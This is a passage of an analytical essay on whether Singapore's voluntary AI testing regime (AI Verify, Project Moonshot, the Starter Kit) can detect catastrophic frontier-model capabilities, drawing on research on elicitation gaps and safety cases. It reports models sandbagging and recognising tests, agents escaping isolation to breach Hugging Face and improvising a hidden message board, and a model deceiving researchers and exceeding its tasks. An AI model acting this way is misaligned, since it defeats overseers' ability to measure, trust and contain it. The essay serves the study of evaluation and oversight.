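# Can testing-based AI assurance catch catastrophic frontier capabilities? The researchers' arguments, applied to Singapore's AI Verify

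## What Singapore's voluntary tests measure

Assurance means evidence and independent checking that give outsiders grounds to trust a system. Singapore has built much of its AI policy on assurance, which is voluntary for companies. The government publishes testing methods, gives away software that runs the tests, and accredits private firms to carry them out. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, do most of this work.

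The worst dangers of AI come mainly from frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable that exist. Safety researchers worry that these models could have catastrophic capabilities, which are abilities that could cause mass harm if somebody misused them or if the model used them autonomously. The standard example is serious help with a biological weapon, and another is autonomous hacking. To find out whether a model has such an ability, testers run a capability evaluation, which measures what the model can do rather than what it usually does or agrees to do. Researchers disagree about how much a clean result proves. Most of Singapore's published tests are not capability evaluations, because they measure how a finished application behaves.

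Testers have two basic methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide to testing products built on large language models (LLMs), compares it to a student's exam and its answer sheet. Red teaming is open-ended probing, by people or programs, that tries to make a system fail.

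### From a checklist to accredited testers

The oldest part of the scheme is the AI Verify Testing Framework of 2022. According to the AI Verify Foundation, organisations use it to assess their systems against 11 internationally recognised governance principles. IMDA extended it from traditional to generative AI in 2025. The framework is a process checklist, so it covers what a company does more than how its system performs. One item recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms", but it doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as a pass.

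Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's open-source toolkit, supplies some of the tests. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* takes the user through a few screens to choose an application or a bare model, paste in an access key and pick a risk. Anyone with access to a frontier model could therefore use Moonshot to test it, but what they learned would depend on which tests the toolkit includes.

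IMDA set out those tests in the Starter Kit, which it published in January 2026 after a public consultation in which more than 60 companies gave feedback. The kit is voluntary and covers five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs written to override an application's safeguards). A company first picks the risks that matter for its application, decides how thoroughly to test for them and sets a passing mark. It then tests the application's outputs and its parts, such as input and output filters. Finally, it compares the results with the passing mark and decides what to fix.

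IMDA sets no common passing mark. It leaves the choice to each organisation, reasoning that an error in a poetry application does little harm while an error in a medical chatbot may hurt someone. It suggests comparing results with benchmarks such as human performance, rival products or the underlying model. It also wants a few "hard-gates", such as zero failures on the benchmark for illegal content like terrorist material. IMDA warns that an application that clears this gate may still produce such content in edge cases. The kit's worked example is Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. An application could give 80 unsafe answers and still pass on the overall score, although a single failure in the gravest categories should prompt an investigation.

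The dangerous abilities sit in the models, but IMDA defends testing applications on the grounds that they "have the most direct impact on citizens", while most discussion of testing has been about models. The AI Verify Foundation made the same case in its report on the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation considers work on model safety necessary, but argues that it cannot by itself make an application reliable enough for a hospital or a bank. One of the pilot's applications summarised medical reports. A colonoscopy summary that leaves out the number of polyps may be worthless however good the rest is, and a general test of the underlying model is unlikely to check for that.

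The rest of the rationale concerns sequence. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, put testing first and standards "eventually" in *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, and said that testing methods and test data still needed a lot of work. Participants in the pilot also wanted common standards, and some asked for accreditation of testers, so that two firms testing the same system would reach the same result. Singapore has since proposed an international standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore says in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* that the standard builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit.

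In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists its four steps as identifying risks, designing tests, analysing results and logs, and monitoring and retesting. Testers look at how the agent carried out a task as well as the result. They check which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions, as Chee reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026). To explain why the kit was needed, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, cited recent incidents. An experimental OpenAI agent had accessed non-public information in an Australian government system, and another agent, sent to book a gym class, had found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waitlist. This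 kind of log analysis could expose an unsuspected hacking ability if the agent happened to use it during the test, but its purpose is to establish whether the agent stayed within its limits.

On the same day, the foundation named AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five firms in its AI Tester Accreditation Programme. All five are also listed as testers in the 2025 pilot. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers particular testing skills. The foundation checks these skills against guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and also checks the firm's finances and track record. On its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* page, the foundation tells buyers that an accredited firm's assessment does not guarantee safety and does not cover later changes to the system or "emergent risks". A dangerous ability that appears unexpectedly in a new model would seem to be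 such a risk.

### Behaviour and capability

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing in Moonshot to a test for catastrophic capability. IMDA recommends using it to test for content that is socially harmful or illegal in a Western context, and is developing counterparts for Singapore and Southeast Asia. The prompts in version 1.0 fall into twelve hazard categories, one of which, "indiscriminate weapons", covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives. IMDA's definition of undesirable content includes the same weapons.

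Moonshot sends each prompt to the system under test and passes the answer to another model, LlamaGuard-2-8B, which labels it acceptable or unacceptable. IMDA chose this evaluator because it let fewer unacceptable answers through than the alternatives considered. A refusal counts as acceptable, so a model that knows nothing about growing a pathogen and a model that knows a great deal but refuses to discuss it both get a perfect score on the weapons prompts. The difference would show only if someone got past the knowledgeable model's safeguards, with a clever prompt or further training. IMDA itself cautions that fine-tuning a model can erode its safeguards.

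The score of a finished application is an even weaker measure of the model's abilities, because IMDA's output testing treats the application as a black box, with all its filters in place. The model may write a full answer to a dangerous question, but if the output filter deletes it, the application passes. That is the right result for someone deciding whether to put a chatbot on an airport's website, but it is not evidence about what the model can do. The score can also mislead in the other direction, since a weak model that gives wrong instructions for making a nerve agent may fail the benchmark while posing little danger.

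The kit does include tests of how easily a user can get undesirable content out of an application. These measure the strength of the safeguards, whereas capability researchers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. The cybersecurity entries in IMDA's list of recommended benchmarks also lean towards measuring defences. IMDA takes the prompt injection part of CyberSecEval 4, a test suite by Meta, which measures how well an application withstands an attack but not how well the model could mount one.

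The kit relies on model developers to test the abilities of the model itself. IMDA notes that most major developers test their own models, and tells application builders that they can use those results to judge how likely a risk is. This implies, though IMDA does not say so, that a Singaporean company using the kit takes the developer's findings on catastrophic capabilities largely on trust.

IMDA says benchmarks suit "known knowns", such as foreseeable risks and common jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). It acknowledges that they may miss emergent behaviour in the underlying model and undiscovered jailbreaks. For those it recommends red teaming, which it defines as probing an application's output. In one IMDA case study, the firm Prism Eval attacked Changi Airport's customer service chatbot with a program that kept rewriting its prompts based on the chatbot's replies.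 The attacks targeted six categories, including violence and illegal activities. Adaptive attacks like this find more weaknesses than a fixed list of prompts does, but these are still weaknesses in the safeguards.

### How much a clean score shows

If a benchmark measures the right thing, how much a clean result shows depends on the number of prompts and the failure rate. If each prompt has the same chance p of producing a failure, independently of the others, the chance that n prompts all go well is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

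IMDA advises a minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If a company runs 200 prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. This is the p for which (1 − p)^200 = 0.05. An application with that failure rate would show no failures in a 200-prompt test about one time in twenty.

| Prompts run, with no failure | Where the number comes from | True failure rate could still be (95% confidence) |
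|---|---|---|
| 50 | Upper end of IMDA's minimum for a narrow topic | 5.8% |
| 200 | Upper end of its minimum for a wider topic | 1.5% |
| 1,600 | All the prompts in Litmus | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | A footnote in the Starter Kit | 0.03% |

The footnote in the last row contains a mistake. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category. The formula gives about 92,000 (ln(0.0001) / ln(0.9999)). With 10,000 prompts, the chance of catching at least one failure is only about 63%.

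IMDA refers readers to the report on the Assurance Pilot, where the figure appears in a guest article by Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing company Guardrails AI. He gives no derivation. The 10,000 may come from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives the average number of prompts per failure. Mohiuddin and IMDA both use the figure to argue that brute-force testing is impractical, and the correct number strengthens their argument. Ordinary practice is also far from providing such confidence. The AI Verify Foundation found that most testers in the pilot ran a few hundred cases, and only two ran tens or hundreds of thousands.

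The formula also assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from those the application will receive, which is a more serious limit than sample size. Benchmark writers instead try to cover a list of topics, so the 1.5% holds for prompts like theirs and may be wrong for real use. Attackers don't choose prompts at random either. Someone who wants help with a weapon searches for a prompt that works, varies the ones that nearly work, and can reuse a successful one or share it. A failure that would occur once in a million ordinary conversations may then occur nearly every time for someone who has found such a prompt.

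Failure rate is a sensible measure for a customer service chatbot, because the harm grows with the number of bad answers. With a catastrophic capability, one success may be enough to cause severe harm, so a tester would want to know whether any working prompt exists and how long a determined person would need to find it. One of the Starter Kit's red-teaming measures, the number of turns before an application gives an unsafe response, comes closer to this, but it still depends on the attacker's skill.

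### Frontier models outside AI Verify

Singapore deals with frontier models mostly through other channels. Its AI Safety Institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, evaluates models for safety risks and contributed to the kit for agents. In April 2025 the country hosted a meeting of AI researchers from several countries, including the United States and China. The meeting led to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a non-binding research agenda that divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. Its priorities for assessing risks include better ways to measure dangerous capabilities.

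Access to the models is scarcer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers, and it limited access to selected firms. On June 12, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. The two will jointly develop evaluation methods, share information and, as TechNode Global reported, write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. IMDA's interest was partly defensive. It told Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, that earlier access would let trusted partners prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Microsoft was a somewhat indirect partner for this because, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, it is not a leading developer of frontier models,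 though it sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through its cloud service.

Singapore then signed an agreement with Anthropic on October 14, the day of the agent kit and the first accreditations. The company pledged to hold technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models, and the memorandum also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, gave as a reason that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, confirmed to reporters that day that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*). Unless that changes, Singapore's evaluators will probably get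 access to a new Claude model at about the same time as customers do.

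## Why a passed test does not show that a capability is absent

Suppose Singapore's evaluators got early access to a new frontier model and it failed a series of hacking problems. The model would then pass the test, because the test checks for dangerous capabilities. But the evaluators would learn less from this result than from a success, which would show that the model can solve such problems. The model that failed may lack the ability, or it may only have needed better tools, a different prompt or more attempts.

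The central argument of *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is that a test can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, by showing that it can do at least this much, but cannot set an upper bound. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### The elicitation gap

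The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what they could have got it to do with better methods. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long surpassed. The test was CyberSecEval 2, an earlier edition of the Meta suite from which IMDA takes its prompt injection benchmark. In one part, the model had to exploit buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write more data into a program's memory than the program has set aside for it.

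Meta's researchers gave the model the program's source code and asked for a single string that would exploit the flaw, without letting it write out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this unrealistically hard. They built Naptime, a system that let a model work more like a human researcher. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, taking up to 16 steps per attempt. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's average scores with each method, where 1.00 is a perfect score.

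| Method | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Barnett and Thiergart write that GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of the buffer overflows to 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. The 5% is Meta's published score, and Glazunov and Brand got 2% when they reran the test. These are average scores, not the share of flaws exploited, because an input of roughly the right length earned half marks. In the rerun with the original prompt, all of the model's points came from half marks. It did not fully exploit any flaw, even in 20 attempts, so the improvement was larger than Barnett and Thiergart's summary suggests.

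The gap was much smaller in the memory corruption tests, where the model had to crash a program. A tester therefore can't measure the gap once and correct every later score by that amount. Even one added sentence, telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the buffer overflows from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

Naptime's report gives two reasons for caution about the high scores. Glazunov and Brand found that some of the memory corruption problems had an unintended easy solution, and the table shows the scores after they removed it. So a success proves an ability only if the model did what the test was meant to require. They also warned that solving isolated exercises is very different from autonomous security research, in which much of the work is finding the right place to look.

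A case from July 2026 suggests that tests can still understate what models can do, although Barnett and Thiergart expected, while very unsure, that elicitation might get easier once developers trained models to use tools. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that it had meant to isolate from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents working on separate tasks shared their discoveries and pooled their computing power, which took them "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". A score for each agent working by itself would not have measured this joint ability. The break-in also did not improve the agents' scores, so someone who looked only at the scores would have missed it.

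A model's abilities can also grow after the test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to produce an answer. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might learn the missing skill from material a user gives it.

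Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a partial remedy in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He argues that developers will underestimate the risk unless they test versions of a model trained to do a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, as well as possible. When he wrote, only OpenAI had committed to such testing, and he found limited evidence that it was following through. One reader replied that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet when the model is released, because users later build better tools around it. Barnett and Thiergart add that this kind of training works when people can supply examples, as they can for known types of software flaw, but that nobody has examples of an attack no human has thought of.

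A clean result is more reassuring when the test was more likely to reveal the capability. Suppose a tester initially sees a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous capability, and that the test would reveal it, if present, with probability s. Suppose also that a model without the capability never succeeds at the test. If the model does not succeed, then by Bayes' rule, the remaining chance that it has the capability is 0.3(1 − s) / (0.3(1 − s) + 0.7). With s at 0.9 the chance drops to about 4%, but with s at 0.3 it drops only to about 23%.

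Barnett and Thiergart in effect object that nobody knows s, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. Running more prompts of the same kind helps with the sampling error discussed earlier but may barely raise s, as the 20 failed attempts with the original CyberSecEval prompt showed. But s surely varies between tests. If experts have trained a model for a task, given it good tools and seen it fail by a wide margin, it probably cannot do the task at present. Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion that failures are not strong evidence is most convincing for quick tests and for models that come close to succeeding.

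### Threats that testers did not think of

Even perfect elicitation reveals only the abilities that testers look for. Barnett and Thiergart expect AI systems to have very different strengths from people, because the systems learn from different material. For instance, a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that human experts had missed, and those experts would not have covered these threats in a biosecurity test.

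In the Hugging Face breach, an ability appeared where developers had not planned for it. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of its training experiments, but the agents found a way to use a shared software store as a message board and divided up work through it. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know of the message board or understand how much it mattered. They rebuilt the store, testing resumed, and within days the agents had a new message board.

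Developers try to anticipate such surprises by testing for precursors, lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is reliable. The dangerous ability might follow its precursor before the next scheduled test, or a single improvement might produce both at once.

### Models that recognise tests

The arguments so far assume that the model tries its best. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, in experiments. They also find that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which they say could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. Their report has more than 100 contributors, and Singapore has a representative on its advisory panel.

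A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but if it has some reason to hide an ability, recognising the test gives it the chance to sandbag. In the calculation above, s might then be lowest for the models that worry testers most, and a clean result from one of them would be very weak evidence that the ability is absent. Ordinary software does not cause this problem, because it cannot tell that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

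Testers can still check for sandbagging to some extent, if they can see the model's reasoning and the reasoning is informative. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and used another AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming strategically, though it also caught many cases of cheating. METR warned that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that models were cheating more and learning when someone was evaluating them. Testers then have to work out how a model that can detect an evaluation would behave outside one.

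### Harm before release

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a frontier model just before release is too late for some of the risks. Crash tests before sale are early enough for cars because the danger is mostly to the people who will use them, but somebody could steal a frontier model as soon as it exists. Employees could also misuse it inside the company, and during training or internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model), the model itself could pursue goals that nobody intended. METR still considers pre-release testing likely to be necessary, but recommends that developers also test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before a model is in wide use internally.

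The breach in July 2026 bore this out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own internal systems. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this, so a rule requiring testing before public release would not have applied to it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

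Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded from the episode that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He wrote that a smart misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal tests. His conclusion seems right for models that act on their own, but less so for misuse by outsiders, most of whom still have to wait for the release.

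The breach also shows that the thorough elicitation Adler and other sceptics ask for carries its own risk. A test that is better at drawing out a dangerous ability is also more dangerous to run, and it needs an environment that the model cannot escape from. OpenAI was running its models with reduced safeguards to find out what they could do, and the agents that caused the breach were using very large amounts of reasoning. Chan thinks earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but doubts that anyone can reliably contain something much smarter than its makers.

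### Testers against attackers

Defenders of testing have a good reply to much of this when the risk is misuse. A terrorist or criminal also has to elicit the dangerous ability. If skilled testers with plenty of time can't get useful help with a weapon from a model, a less skilled attacker probably can't either. Testers would then only need to be better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities, and wouldn't need to establish an upper bound on what the model can do.

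Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle show that a capability is absent, but only under demanding conditions. The testers must consider every route to harm that an attacker might find, and be better than the attacker at exploiting it. They can gain this advantage if they are given things that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train it further for the dangerous task. The advantage lasts only while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, stay secret, because anyone who steals them can do the same training.

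Whether the conditions are met also depends on the attacker. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states, which have money and specialists and keep their abilities classified. A state may have little reason to use a model that is no better than its own experts, but it has more reason once a model exceeds human abilities or makes an attack much cheaper to repeat. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that no existing tests met the conditions, and that a determined state could probably steal a frontier model's weights.

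Open-weight release, in which a developer lets anyone download the weights, removes the testers' advantage altogether. Attackers can strip out the safeguards and train the model for their own purposes. They can also keep trying new techniques for as long as copies exist, so testers have to anticipate everything that anyone will invent in that time. If somebody finds a better way to elicit a dangerous ability from a closed model, the developer can restrict access or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A passed test before an open-weight release therefore has to support a much stronger claim than the same test of a closed model.

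For biological weapons, several leading developers no longer claim that tests have ruled out the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The companies now rely on filters to block harmful answers and on security to stop extremists from stealing the weights. The post questions whether the security is good enough. If it isn't, a successful test of the filters gives little information about what a thief could do, because a thief can run the model without them.

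### Tests that are too easy

Testers also need tasks that are hard enough to show where a model's abilities end. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, reported its estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the uncertainty was mostly on the upper side. Cotra explained that the model had come close to solving the whole benchmark, which left few tasks on which to see it fail.

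METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish on tasks where success is hard to verify (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Although the update concerns abilities that matter for AI research, not weapons, some of the difficulty probably applies to biology too. A computer can check within seconds whether a program has crashed, but finding out whether a model's laboratory advice works may take weeks of experiments, which would themselves be dangerous if the advice concerned a pathogen.

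Harder tests of hacking are possible but expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios that a client had asked for a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

### If Moonshot tested for dangerous capabilities

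Project Moonshot, the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit, now lacks benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. None of these researchers discusses the toolkit, but their arguments suggest that adding such benchmarks would make it more informative. If a model solved hard problems in hacking or virology, that would be real evidence of a dangerous ability, and a company or regulator could act on it. A well-designed benchmark would also not treat a refusal as evidence that the model is harmless, which the Starter Kit's weapons prompts do.

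Better engineering could narrow the elicitation gap. Moonshot could let models use tools and make many attempts, as Naptime did, instead of grading one answer to each prompt. Training a version of the model for the dangerous task would be harder, because the tester would need the weights or the developer's help. The benchmark would still cover only threats that its writers had thought of, and a model might still recognise it as a test. Publishing the questions in an open-source toolkit could make them easier to recognise, since they might end up in later models' training data.

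The timing would hardly change. Moonshot's users connect to a model with an access key, so they normally test it after the developer has trained it, used it internally and released it. They would also have much the same access as any paying customer, including a malicious one. A clean result would then not meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition for ruling out misuse, unless the testers were more skilled than every attacker with an account.

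## The case for deeper audits and safety cases

Many researchers accept these limits but still think assurance can be useful, provided testers get deeper access and someone checks the reasoning from test results to a claim of safety. They can point to dangers that developers found before release.

### What testing has caught

Anthropic learned how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack by setting it to work on real software. The model found thousands of flaws, nearly all without human guidance, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic restricted access to the model because of these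 abilities, which it attributes to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning.

The problem OpenAI caught in September 2026 concerned a model's behaviour more than its abilities. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

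OpenAI had raised its safety standards over the summer. It wrote in its account of preparing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, that after the Hugging Face breach it paused some frontier training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and thresholds. Its safety overview of Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, which would meet part of METR's objection to testing only before public release. OpenAI's other new precautions include stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full reasoning.

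These catches show that tests can work, but not how often they fail. Testers who find ten dangers may have found all of them or only a tenth. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Tests may also miss a different kind of danger from the kind they catch. They will catch a model that deceives its testers clumsily but miss one that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", but Transformer, a publication on AI, pointed out that it is remarkably aware of being evaluated. When the UK's AI Security Institute put the model in an environment like those of the summer's incidents, it wrote malicious code and tried to manipulate people to solve a task. OpenAI's tests stopped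 GPT-6.1, but they could still have let similar behaviour through in GPT-6.

Two teams searching separately could give a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed. Suppose the first finds eight problems, the second finds six, and four are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, which suggests that its six are about half of all the problems. The total would then be about 12, and the teams have found ten, so both have missed about two. But this works only if the teams' misses are unrelated. If the model hides the same ability from both, the estimate will be too low, so a second team adds most when it has different methods or deeper access.

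### The premises of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) divides it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, which they build to a specification and whose failures they can analyse in advance. AI developers, however, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A safety case for AI therefore has to rest more on tests and be updated whenever the model changes.

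Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and its evidence is that the model failed a set of laboratory problems. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, uses a similar claim to illustrate what outside reviewers can examine. The claim follows from the evidence only if certain premises hold. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want developers to state premises of this kind openly.

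The developer must first list every way a novice could use the model to cause harm. Barnett and Thiergart think this may be possible for misuse, but few developers publish anything outsiders could check. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated twelve developers' written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Only xAI had published a step-by-step model of how AI could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon, and none of the twelve had committed to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk.

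The laboratory problems must also represent the real task. A model's failure on them is reassuring only if it would need the skill they test to help with the weapon. The argument does not hold if a novice can bypass the step that requires this skill, or if the problems are harder than the real task, because in that case a model might fail them and still be useful. An outside biologist could examine this premise without running the model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests asking whether the questions capture the real bottleneck in making a weapon, and whether they measure more than general microbiology.

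The premise about elicitation is that testers got at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. To justify it, a developer would have to document what its testers had that attackers lack, and what they tried. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's policy 90% for how well it justifies the claim that its elicitation is comprehensive, and Anthropic's and Microsoft's 75% each. Five of the twelve companies got 0%, because nothing in their policies indicated awareness that elicitation should match what attackers can do. These scores rate written commitments rather than the quality of the testing, but a reviewer would still find nothing about elicitation to check in those five policies.

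Finally, later changes must not add the ability. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this for future models, where a developer has to track everything that could raise capabilities, including data, algorithms and computing power. They think this may be feasible if developers report honestly, but currently see no way to show that warning signs will come early enough. A similar but smaller difficulty arises when a developer fine-tunes a released model or connects it to a new tool. Regular retesting helps, and Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Seven of the twelve policies scored 10% or less on how often the company would repeat its tests.

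The argument needs all four premises. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66%. For that chance to reach 99%, each premise would need a probability of about 99.75%. The claim could still be true if a premise failed, but the developer would not have shown it.

### When a developer cannot justify a premise

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers who rely on evaluations to list the assumptions behind them, publish the list where that is safe, and justify the assumptions to outside experts. If a developer provides no list, or the experts find the justifications inadequate, development and certain deployments should stop. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". Testers could still run evaluations whose assumptions nobody can justify,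 because the results may be informative, but developers could not use those results to argue that a system is safe.

This is a demanding rule, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves think many of the assumptions cannot be well justified yet. The novice with a biological weapon is one of the easier cases. A system that acts on its own is harder because testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with. If regulators had applied the rule strictly when it was proposed, they would probably have had to halt much of frontier development.

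Singapore published its Starter Kit after *Declare and Justify*, but the paper's premises can be used to assess what a report produced with the kit would contribute. The report would contain little about threats, because the kit covers weapons only as a category of undesirable content and doesn't describe the routes to a weapon. It would provide no evidence for the second premise, since the kit's prompts do not stand in for any step in making a weapon. It would address elicitation only in part, through attacks on the application's safeguards. It would also provide no evidence for the fourth premise, because the results describe only the version that the company tested.

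The same report would be more useful in a safety case where the developer concedes that the model has the ability but claims that safeguards keep novices from using it. Several leading developers now rely on this kind of argument. Red teaming the finished application would provide direct evidence for that claim, at least for novices who use that application.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise the broader objection that safety cases do not aim to cover all risks or to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The biological example leaves out hacking and any help the model might give to a trained biologist. It also does not quantify "serious help", so a regulator could not use it to decide whether one model is riskier than another.

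Defenders of safety cases can reply that the format makes gaps visible. A reviewer can see that the list of threats is missing and ask for it, whereas a score of 95% doesn't show what the test left out. Jackson and colleagues would also keep safety cases, using them to organise evidence, in the form of probabilities from risk models, into an argument about deployment. However, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, as the 66% calculation above does, even though a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified.

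The reply is partly right, but a list of threats won't reveal one that nobody has imagined. Reviewers who only read the documents also have to trust them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe how a developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they actually work.

### Audits of the whole company

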